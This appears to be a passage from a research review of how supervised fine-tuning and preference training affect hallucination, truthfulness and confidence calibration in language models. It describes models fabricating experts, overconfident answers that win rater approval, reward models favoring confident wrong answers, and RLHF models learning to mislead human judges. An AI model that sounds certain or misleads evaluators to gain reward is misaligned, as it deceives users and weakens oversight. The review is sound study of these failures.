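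With the warning in the prompt, however, the SFT model gave false answers to 14.8 percent of the questions and the standard InstructGPT to 39.0 percent. The version of InstructGPT without continued training on pretraining text gave false answers to only 5.6 percent under the same prompt. That continued training, which OpenAI added to protect performance on other tests, is therefore a more likely cause of the higher rate than the preferences themselves.

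Without the warning, the one exception was the smallest standard InstructGPT, which gave slightly fewer true answers than GPT-3 of the same size (29.7 against 31.2 percent).

Neither question filtering nor comparison with a base model, two common objections to TruthfulQA results, explains the gains. The gains were only a couple of percentage points smaller on the questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans had not filtered against GPT-3, and they also appear in comparisons with SFT.

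The grading is a more serious concern. The main text describes human evaluations, but the appendix describes specially trained models as the judges. In the original study, the automatic judge was less reliable on longer answers. InstructGPT tended to give long, hedged answers, which a judge may have scored too highly. Still, such errors would have to be very large to explain the whole difference between 27 and 75 percent.

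Differences in how easily raters can spot errors may help explain why preference training reduces myths but increases additions to a supplied text. Many raters know, or can quickly find out, that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis. The correct claim is also in the pretraining text, so preference training only has to make the model more likely to give it. Checking a long answer against a document takes more work, and a small addition can look helpful. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tests it.

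The percentages also don't show how the form of the false answers changed. Ouyang and colleagues asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 replied that eating socks lets you taste "the essence of enlightenment". InstructGPT wrote that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain leave its altered state, and added that there was no hard scientific evidence. Both answers accepted the false premise and would count equally as errors, but a reader would find InstructGPT's harder to dismiss because it cited invented experts and sounded like a sober explanation. The researchers chose the question to show the model's weakness with false premises, and they suspect that the training data contained few such questions.

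OpenAI's other models also improved on TruthfulQA, although those comparisons isolate the effect of preference training less well. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and cite pages. Its best version gave true answers to 75 percent of the questions and answers that were both true and informative to 54 percent. Training on demonstrations, training on human comparisons and access to search could each have contributed to its gain over GPT-3, which could not search.

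OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the GPT-4 base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA. Post-training greatly improved GPT-4's score but worsened its calibration. The report attributes the improvement to RLHF but doesn't give a separate score for an SFT model. The results therefore support the claim that training after pretraining reduced imitative falsehoods, but they don't show which stage was responsible.

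### A study that found lower truthfulness

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found the reverse. They trained four openly available base models, Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, on about 100,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations. They first ran SFT on the response that people had preferred in each pair. From the same SFT model, they then separately ran PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model.

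Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25 percent across the four models and both methods. This appears to be a relative fall, not 25 percentage points, because Li and colleagues describe a change from 56.8 to about 39 percent on another test as an improvement of 31 percent. A relative fall of 25 percent would reduce an accuracy of 40 percent to 30 percent.

Most of the fall came from SFT, before preference training began. Li and colleagues use "RLHF" for the whole sequence of training, including SFT, so their title is accurate by that definition. A reader who thinks the title refers only to PPO or DPO will attribute most of the fall to the wrong stage.

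The study's result still differs from InstructGPT's, where the SFT model did at least as well as GPT-3. The training data is a more likely explanation than model size, which can't fully explain the difference because InstructGPT improved even at 6 billion parameters. Contractors wrote InstructGPT's example answers, whereas the responses in Anthropic's data came from a language model, and the preferred one was only the better of two. If both contained a falsehood, SFT taught the new model to imitate it. The people comparing Anthropic's responses were also looking for helpfulness and harmlessness in general, while OpenAI had told its contractors to consider truthfulness.

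The tests also differ in form. Ouyang and colleagues had the models write answers, while Li and colleagues had theirs choose from four or five options without worked examples, partly because written answers take more labor to grade. A small model that has just learned to chat may become worse at picking an option without stating more myths in conversation. The options also contain clues, so a change in accuracy can also reflect a change in how the model uses them.

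To settle the matter, someone would need to give both sets of models both forms of the test. Until then, Li and colleagues' result is good evidence that training on ordinary preference data doesn't always make models more truthful, but weak evidence that preference training itself makes them less truthful.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a separate suspect

The imitation argument implies that SFT may also cause hallucination. To test this, researchers need to control how much of the training material is new to the model.

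In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested which factual questions a Google language model could already answer, then fine-tuned it on questions with correct answers, varying the share of facts that were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could previously answer, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned. Stopping the training early prevented most of the added errors.

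This result supports the imitation argument and comes from a nearly decisive test of it. The training answers were correct and no one had ranked them, so neither false training examples nor human preferences can explain the errors. But the experiment covers short factual questions, while a typical SFT dataset contains many tasks, such as rewriting an email, that depend much less on obscure facts.

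*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) adds a likely mechanism. When a fine-tuned model gets a question unlike anything it knows, its answer drifts towards the answers that training paired with other unfamiliar questions. If those answers were specific names and dates, the model produces a plausible name or date. When the researchers replaced them with "I don't know", the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. A developer can therefore change how a model responds to gaps in its knowledge by changing the answers paired with unfamiliar training questions, without removing every such question.

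In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues, a different team from the one that created TruthfulQA, studied both SFT and reinforcement learning. They found that the usual process fails to make models more factual and often leads them to state more falsehoods. They too trace part of the problem to SFT on knowledge that is new to the model. They trace another part to reinforcement learning rewards that favor longer, more detailed answers, which give a model more opportunities to be wrong. Both stages can therefore add false statements, and comparing a base model with a finished assistant would combine their effects.

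In InstructGPT, SFT cut fabrication from 41.4 to 7.8 percent on tasks with a supplied text. The contractor and the model had the same document, so the contractor's answer rarely needed outside knowledge, and SFT could teach the model to stay within the text. This result is compatible with the findings above because the imitation argument applies to questions without a source, where the contractor may know more than the model.

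The results for GPT-2 fit this distinction reasonably well. SFT raised the number of accurate summaries from 6 to 19 out of 30 for news articles, but only from 6 to 8 for Reddit posts. Reddit users summarize their own experiences and can easily add details they left out of the post. Professional writers produce news highlights to match an article, though Stiennon and colleagues found that these highlights also contain additions. Ziegler and colleagues did not test this explanation, and Reddit posts may simply be harder to summarize.

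Like preference training, SFT therefore has no single effect on hallucination. It can teach a model to use a source, to abstain or to guess, depending on how the example answers relate to what the model can see or already knows.

### The text-davinci-002 correction

All these comparisons assume that we know which training each model received. For one widely used OpenAI model, many people were wrong about this.

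In 2022, OpenAI offered customers text-davinci-002, one of its InstructGPT models. A much-discussed online essay described the model's "mode collapse", meaning that it gave nearly the same output each time someone repeated a prompt. In the title, the author attributed this to RLHF. The author had discussed the behavior with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had questioned the attribution. Then several credible sources told the author that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. The author published a correction and removed RLHF from the title.

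OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) had warned in a footnote that the InstructGPT models available to customers were trained on the same human feedback data as those in the research paper, though with a "similar but slightly different training method". It did not describe the method, and most readers reasonably assumed that a model called InstructGPT had been trained as the InstructGPT paper described.

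OpenAI later explained that it had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. It did not use reinforcement learning with PPO until the next model, text-davinci-003.

Even with this correction, human preferences could still be a cause. Raters chose which model outputs went into the training data, so their tastes shaped the model even without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The outputs also came from a mixture of earlier models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned from them, through SFT, a failure that preference training had created. Someone who tested only the SFT model would then wrongly attribute the failure to another source.

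The same problem affects any measurement of hallucination that treats text-davinci-002 as a model after RLHF. The measured rate may be right, but the model was trained in a different way. One reader of the correction proposed comparing it with text-davinci-003 to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Another pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed each model's training data, so a difference between them could come from the data as easily as from the method.

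## Confidence and internal signals before and after preference training

Even if preference training added no false statements, it could do harm by making a model equally confident in its right and wrong answers. If every answer comes with 95 percent confidence, a user can't use that figure to decide which answers to check first.

Training can affect a model's stated confidence and its answer probabilities differently. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) counts behavior such as hedging or refusing as a third sign of confidence. Another way to measure confidence is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which indicates low confidence by this measure, but a user who asked only once would not have seen the disagreement.

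### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known comparison is a pair of plots in the GPT-4 technical report. OpenAI tested the model before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The researchers recorded the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the letters A, B, C and D on each question, grouped answers with similar probabilities, and plotted how often the answers in each group were right. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the match was significantly worse after post-training.

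The base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI used to test them, so RLHF had not made the model less knowledgeable.

The plots cover one model and one kind of question, answered with a single letter. People who chat with GPT-4 mostly ask open questions and never see these probabilities. OpenAI compared only the base model with the finished one and withheld the training details, so the plots can't show whether SFT or RLHF made calibration worse.

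Developers have rarely repeated the comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most later evidence therefore comes from smaller models with downloadable weights.

### Repairing the probabilities

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found a similar loss of calibration about eight months before the GPT-4 report. Their paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, mainly studied base models, the largest of which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In what they call a quick experiment, they also tested models that had gone through RLHF. These looked very poorly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

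Temperature is a setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less even. Applying a temperature T means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 2.5, probabilities of 97 and 3 percent become 80 and 20 percent, and the favored answer stays the same.

The reweighting formula shows how preference training could produce such an exaggeration. Suppose the SFT model gives one answer a probability of 80 percent and another 20 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.21 in favor of the likelier answer multiplies the odds by about 8, which raises that answer's probability to about 97 percent.

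A temperature is a single number with no information about the questions, so it can repair calibration only if the model still gives higher probabilities where it is more often right. RLHF had therefore exaggerated the confidence signal in Anthropic's models without erasing it. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the signal too much for a temperature adjustment to correct.

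A single temperature also can't correct every change in confidence. If training multiplies the odds of an answer by 8, a 50 percent probability becomes 89 percent, and no finite temperature brings it back to 50. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the shift after RLHF varies, so its method predicts a separate temperature for each token the model generates. The paper reports that this improves calibration by 10 to 50 percent over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

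Choosing a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, used the base model instead. They adjusted the trained model's temperature until its probabilities were as close as possible to the base model's, using only questions where both models chose the same answer. If the base model prefers B and the trained model prefers C, the base model's confidence in B doesn't indicate whether C is right.

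The method reduced the calibration error of Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, from 23.68 to 8.60 percent on MMLU, slightly better than the 9.75 percent achieved by using known answers to choose a temperature. It also worked when the two models were unrelated. With the base version of Gemma as the guide, GPT-4o's error on medical questions fell from 21.23 to 6.99 percent. The GPT-4o result makes it harder to interpret why the method works, because Gemma cannot have preserved GPT-4o's original confidence. Gemma may just be less confident on questions that are hard for both models.

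Some of the same researchers followed up with *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared the base and trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer, converting the state after each layer into probabilities for the answer options. When the two versions chose the same answer, their layers differed very little, but the trained version ended up more confident. When they chose different answers, their probabilities diverged sharply at one of the middle layers.

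The researchers then adjusted the temperature using both the final probabilities and the behavior of the later layers. This reduced Llama's calibration error from 10.8 to 2.9 percent, while the 2025 method left it at 7.8 percent. These results suggest that much of the overconfidence is added late in a computation that is otherwise mostly unchanged, at least for multiple-choice questions that the base model would have answered the same way.

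### Separating SFT, preference training and the chat format

None of these repairs shows which stage caused the overconfidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) come closest to identifying that stage in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which uses open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They measured the model's confidence as the share of samples in the largest group.

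One study ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of math problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. Many of the post-trained models were not well calibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

For one family, based on Mistral-7B, the researchers compared the base model, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by preference training with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This comparison isolates the effect of preference training, but it covers only one 7-billion-parameter family.

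Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to what each training stage rewards. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70 percent on a group of questions but is right on only 60 percent of them. If there is one alternative answer, lowering the probability to 60 percent reduces the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict from the question roughly which answers it will give. SFT uses the same kind of loss, so it should preserve calibration on questions like those in its training data.

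By contrast, even a reward that never mistakes a false answer for a true one pushes a model towards giving the same answer every time. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and two possible answers have a 60 and 40 percent chance of being right. A model that gives them in those proportions averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a model that always gives the likelier answer averages 0.6. Only the penalty for drifting from the SFT model counteracts this. Raters who prefer confident answers could make calibration worse, but this measure of it can suffer without them.

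Calibration can also fail without any later training. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason step by step through math problems, the models became underconfident. On the easier problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted. The theory predicts poor calibration here because the model can't predict its answer before it has done the reasoning.

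The chat format is another possible cause. Assistants usually receive a conversation with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, while researchers give base models plain text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of the format from that of post-training by also testing post-trained models on plain text. The table gives calibration errors on MMLU, based on the probabilities of all four options.

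| Model | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

On average, post-training raised calibration error by 13.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7, while the chat format added another 2.7 points to the error and 1.1 to accuracy. The effect of post-training on calibration varied too widely for a single figure to describe, with error rising by 2.3 points for the larger Llama and 32 for the smaller Gemma.

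The post-trained models had been through SFT and further stages, and this experiment can't separate their effects. The Mistral comparison points to preference training as a cause of miscalibration, but SFT on other data may well harm calibration too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2023) that identifies instruction tuning and synthetic training data as main causes of miscalibration. Nakkiran's theory predicts calibration only on questions similar to the training data, and contractors' answers to everyday requests are not much like exam questions.

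The chat format also affects how a model judges an answer it has given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each post-trained model the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once as the user's suggestion, and asked whether it was correct. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability the model assigned to "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "high". Presenting the answer as the user's improved calibration without retraining, so some of the overconfidence depends on who is shown as giving the answer.

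### Confidence stated in words

A user can't see a model's probabilities but can ask how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this on five chat models in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They estimated computed confidence by sampling ten answers and taking the share that matched the most common one. For stated confidence, they asked the model for an answer and the probability that it was right. In a variant, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and they used the guess it rated most likely. They compared the methods by calibration error, where lower is better.

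| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated | TruthfulQA, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

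Stated confidence was usually better calibrated, and having the models consider several answers often helped further. On science questions, however, both Claude models did worse with a single stated probability than with sampling. Llama's stated confidence on TriviaQA had a smaller calibration error but was less useful for deciding which answers to discard.

These results show that a model with overconfident probabilities can still give reasonable confidence estimates when asked. They don't show that preference training improved stated confidence, because Tian and colleagues didn't ask base models for it.

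Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was much less well calibrated than their computed confidence. Averaged over six models, the calibration error of stated percentages was 39 percent for the base models and 61 percent for the post-trained models in the chat format. When confidence was computed from the probability of "true", the error was 10 percent for the base models and 29 percent for the post-trained ones. On this test, the base models' stated percentages were already unreliable, and post-training made them worse.

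The two studies seem to disagree partly because they tested different things. Tian and colleagues scored only the answer the model rated most likely, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options, three of which are wrong. A model that states 90 percent confidence in every option is right 25 percent of the time, so its error is 65 points. The same habit adds little error on easy trivia, where the model's own answer is usually right. The newer test exposes agreement with false suggestions, while the older one is closer to asking an assistant a question and then asking how sure it is.

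Ordinary replies rarely include a percentage, so most readers have to judge a model's confidence from its wording. A high temperature can repair the model's probabilities, but *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that it did not make the wording more cautious. Even at the maximum temperature, models still produced expressions of certainty more often than expressions of doubt. Correcting the probabilities may therefore leave users with the same confident prose.

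### Signals of ignorance inside base models

The proposal that reinforcement learning could cure hallucination assumed that a model has some internal signal of whether it has learned a fact. Kadavath and colleagues tested base models for such a signal. They had a model answer each TriviaQA question 30 times, then fine-tuned it to predict from the question alone how often it would be right. The 52-billion-parameter version gave a higher score to a question it usually got right than to one it usually got wrong 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

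Such a predictor might only have learned which questions are hard for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues partly ruled this out by training predictors for two models of similar ability but different pretraining data. Each predictor was somewhat better at predicting its own model's results. The signal carried over unevenly to other tasks, with scores from 61 percent on a story-completion task to 93 percent on arithmetic, and the predicted probabilities on those tasks were often poorly calibrated.

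In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal that existed without such fine-tuning. They asked Gemma 2, a Google model with base and chat versions, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the base model's internal states to break each state into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

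Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. One feature for unknown entities responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the song "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity.

The researchers then changed these features in the chat version while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature in the 2-billion-parameter model made it decline almost every question. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced them slightly, and in one case the model invented details about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter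 Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

They also found part of the mechanism. When the model answers a question about a player, certain components attend to the player's name and retrieve facts associated with it. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made these components attend less to the name, even when the player was famous.

This is good evidence that the chat model's refusals use a signal inherited from the base model. But the researchers added a change about twice the size of the model's normal internal state at that point, so the experiment shows more clearly what the features can do than how much they do in ordinary use. A model can also recognize a name without having learned the requested fact. It might recognize Adam Kalai's name from his papers without having seen his birthday in training, and a strong familiarity signal could then make an invented date more likely.

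Gemma's answers also didn't always reflect the signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, it still leaned towards "yes".

### Neurons linked to hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to detect false answers from a small number of neurons, the units that make up each layer of a model. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer. For each neuron, they measured how much it contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a simple classifier to identify false answers from these measurements, with a penalty that pushed it to use as few neurons as possible.

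In six models, classifiers using fewer than one neuron in a thousand correctly classified 70 to 84 percent of new TriviaQA answers, half of which were false. Classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons were right 56 to 68 percent of the time. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that does not exist, accuracy was 97 percent for Llama-3.3-70B but only 43 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than with random neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons that detect errors about real trivia evidently don't detect pure fabrication.

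To find where the neurons came from, Gao and colleagues applied the same classifiers to the base versions of the six models. The classifiers separated true from false answers better than chance in all six, and on TriviaQA the score exceeded 86 percent for both Mistral models. In most of the models, post-training also changed these neurons' weights less than other neurons'. The researchers conclude that the neurons emerge in pretraining.

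Gao and colleagues also found that amplifying the neurons generally made post-trained models more likely to comply with false premises, misleading documents, users' mistaken objections and harmful requests. They therefore think the neurons encode a general tendency to comply. This is plausible for an assistant, but they ran these tests only on post-trained models. A base model hasn't learned to act as an assistant that pleases users, so the same neurons may do something different in it.

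Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter Gemma models. They could again detect false answers, using as few as two to nine of 348,160 neurons. But of the 22 neurons they found in the general Gemma model across three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier had not picked. Repeating the search on resampled data often produced a different group of neurons, and no neuron appeared for all three sets of questions. The signal is real, but the particular neurons picked are partly an artifact of the method.

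Changing the neurons also had little effect. Switching off nine of them lowered the Gemma model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so the drop could reflect more false answers or more refusals. Cavus and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results don't show whether the neurons come from pretraining.

A detector that works on the base model shows that a signal existed before post-training, but not that the signal causes the base model to hallucinate. The neurons might respond to something that merely accompanies false answers, such as a rare name in the question.

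### Connecting or overriding the signal

If base models carry a usable signal of ignorance, developers only have to train a model to say "I don't know" when the signal is present, rather than teach it from scratch which facts it lacks. This would fit the fine-tuning experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues, whose model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. It also fits Gemma 2, whose developers found that including training examples that encourage refusals improved factuality.

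Training can override the signal just as easily, by teaching the model to answer regardless or by rewarding guesses. Preference training can also inflate the confidence that the model uses to decide whether to abstain. Under the scoring rule that subtracts 9 points for an error, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 90 percent. A model that is right 80 percent of the time but whose confidence has risen to 97 percent will answer. Its confidence implies an average gain of 0.7 points per question, but it will actually lose an average of 1 point.

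In that case, the model inherits the false answers from pretraining, and preference training makes the failure worse by hiding the model's uncertainty. That temperature adjustment works suggests that, in the models tested, much of the information about uncertainty survives and could be recovered.

The signal is less promising for popular myths. When a base model repeats a myth such as the goldfish's three-second memory, it has no gap in its knowledge to detect. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their theory to fail on TruthfulQA for this reason. In Tian and colleagues' study, confidence estimated by sampling also had its largest errors on TruthfulQA for all five chat models. But Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when they were shown the answer options, perhaps because the correction is easier to prefer when it appears beside the myth.

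The studies of features and neurons compare base models with finished assistants, so they don't show whether SFT or preference training connected the signal or overrode it. To find out, researchers would need to follow one model through each stage, measuring how well its internal signal separates right answers from wrong ones and how often it abstains. If abstentions fell during preference training while the separation held steady, training would have overridden the signal. A drop in separation would mean that training had damaged the signal, and changing the temperature could not restore it.

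## Experiments on what human raters and reward models prefer

If preference training rewards confident guessing, human raters should favor confident answers, reward models should learn this preference from the raters' choices, and models trained on those rewards should sound more confident without being correct more often. Researchers have tested all three predictions, though mostly in separate experiments on different models.

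### Raters and assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what a rater's overall score reflects. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, and a separate group scored its quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

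Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the supplied text lowered it much less. The scorers may have cared less about these errors or not noticed them. The annotators who marked errors agreed more about refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64), because a refusal is easier to spot than a false statement, which takes work to check. A model trained on such scores would be penalized more for refusing to answer than for making something up.

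In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either uncertain or authoritative. Crowdworkers again marked the errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone of the answers | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
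|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Dividing reported errors by actual errors suggests that crowdworkers caught roughly 57 percent of the errors in uncertain answers, 21 percent in ordinary ones and 9 percent in authoritative ones. In the earlier illustration of rater incentives, guessing was the better strategy when raters caught fewer than about 36 percent of errors, and the rates for ordinary and authoritative answers are both below that threshold.

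These shares are approximate because the crowdworkers may have marked some correct answers as wrong, and the researchers, who knew what they were testing, checked only about 60 answers per tone. But the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent is too large for either problem to explain.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which causes which, because good answers may seem more assertive to people. The instruction to sound uncertain also raised refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent, which would lower the quality scores whatever raters thought of the tone.

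Their evidence about trained models is weaker. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. But Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, using a different method and a different base model, so the comparison can't show what preference training adds. The researchers call it preliminary.

### A bias against hedging

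*Relying on the Unreliable* examines individual phrases in four collections of comparisons, one of them synthetic, that developers had used to train an open reward model. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 4.47 percent of the preferred texts and 5.02 percent of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72 percent of the preferred texts and 2.95 percent of the rejected ones. Raters therefore mildly disliked hedges, didn't favor expressions of certainty, and liked plain statements best.

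A plain statement sounds confident to most readers. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw the opening words of an AI system's answers to hard questions about capital cities and chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on about 90 percent of the answers that opened with an expression of certainty and about the same share of plain statements, but chose to look up about 90 percent of those that opened with a hedge. Removing hedges in training would therefore be enough to make users trust more false answers.

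Raters may be partly right to dislike hedges. When the same researchers prompted nine chat models to express their confidence on exam questions, hedged answers were right 32 percent of the time and answers that expressed certainty were right 53 percent of the time. If the answers in the training comparisons follow a similar pattern, raters who cared only about correctness would also reject hedged answers more often.

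The reward model had a much stronger bias against hedging than the people whose comparisons it was trained on, who chose hedged texts only 9 percent less often than plain ones. The researchers had it score replies to questions about capital cities with different opening phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the usual formula for reward models, the 5.89-point difference between plain statements and hedges means a 99.7 percent probability that a person prefers the plain statement.

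This contrast exaggerates how much the reward model added. Answers in real comparisons differ in many ways, and a hedge rarely decides between them, whereas the test replies differed in little besides hedging. Even so, reinforcement learning optimizes for the reward model's scores, which strongly favored replies without hedges.

The trained models fit this explanation. OpenAI's base model davinci and its successor text-davinci-002 hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while text-davinci-003, the only one of the three trained with PPO, more often expressed certainty. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 differed in the same way. But OpenAI didn't disclose its training data, and the Llama comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT.

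### Reward models and stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of good and bad answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two answers differed only in their confidence scores, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the high score, even if the answer was bad. When the bad answer had a high score and the good answer had a low one, the reward models chose the bad answer much more often than before.

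The researchers inserted these scores deliberately, and lines such as "Confidence: 9" are rare in reward models' training data. The reward models had probably learned a general association between sounding sure and being preferred, so the result doesn't show that raters had rewarded such lines.

Leng and colleagues also compared two preference-trained models, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, against the right baseline, the SFT models they were trained from. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 on multiple-choice questions. The SFT models gave a wide range of ratings, while the preference-trained models gave mostly high ones. In a larger test on six datasets, ordinary PPO generally made models more accurate than SFT but worsened their calibration. The models' stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

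To test whether the reward model was responsible for the overconfidence, the researchers fine-tuned it to prefer high confidence on the answer people had chosen and low confidence on the one they had rejected, then ran PPO again. On a set of school math problems, this reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary PPO. Calibration was worse in a control run that used the same prompts asking for confidence but kept the original reward model. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias causes at least part of the overconfidence.

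A second repair leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, obtains the reward R for what remains, and compares R with a running average A of recent rewards. With the confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the model receives

R + 2 · (R − A) · (s − 0.5)

Suppose the average reward is 0. A reward of 1 becomes 1.8 if the model states 90 percent confidence and 0.2 if it states 10 percent. A reward of −1 becomes −1.8 at 90 percent confidence and −0.2 at 10 percent. High confidence now raises the reward only for answers that score above average.

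Both repairs are easier to use because they don't require known correct answers. But they treat a preferred or high-scoring answer as correct, so if raters liked a persuasive falsehood, the model would still learn to state it confidently.

### Wrong answers that win more approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge the output of models trained with RLHF. In their main task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. They trained Llama 2 7B by SFT on human answers and arguments, then ran PPO with one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments on this task, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies.

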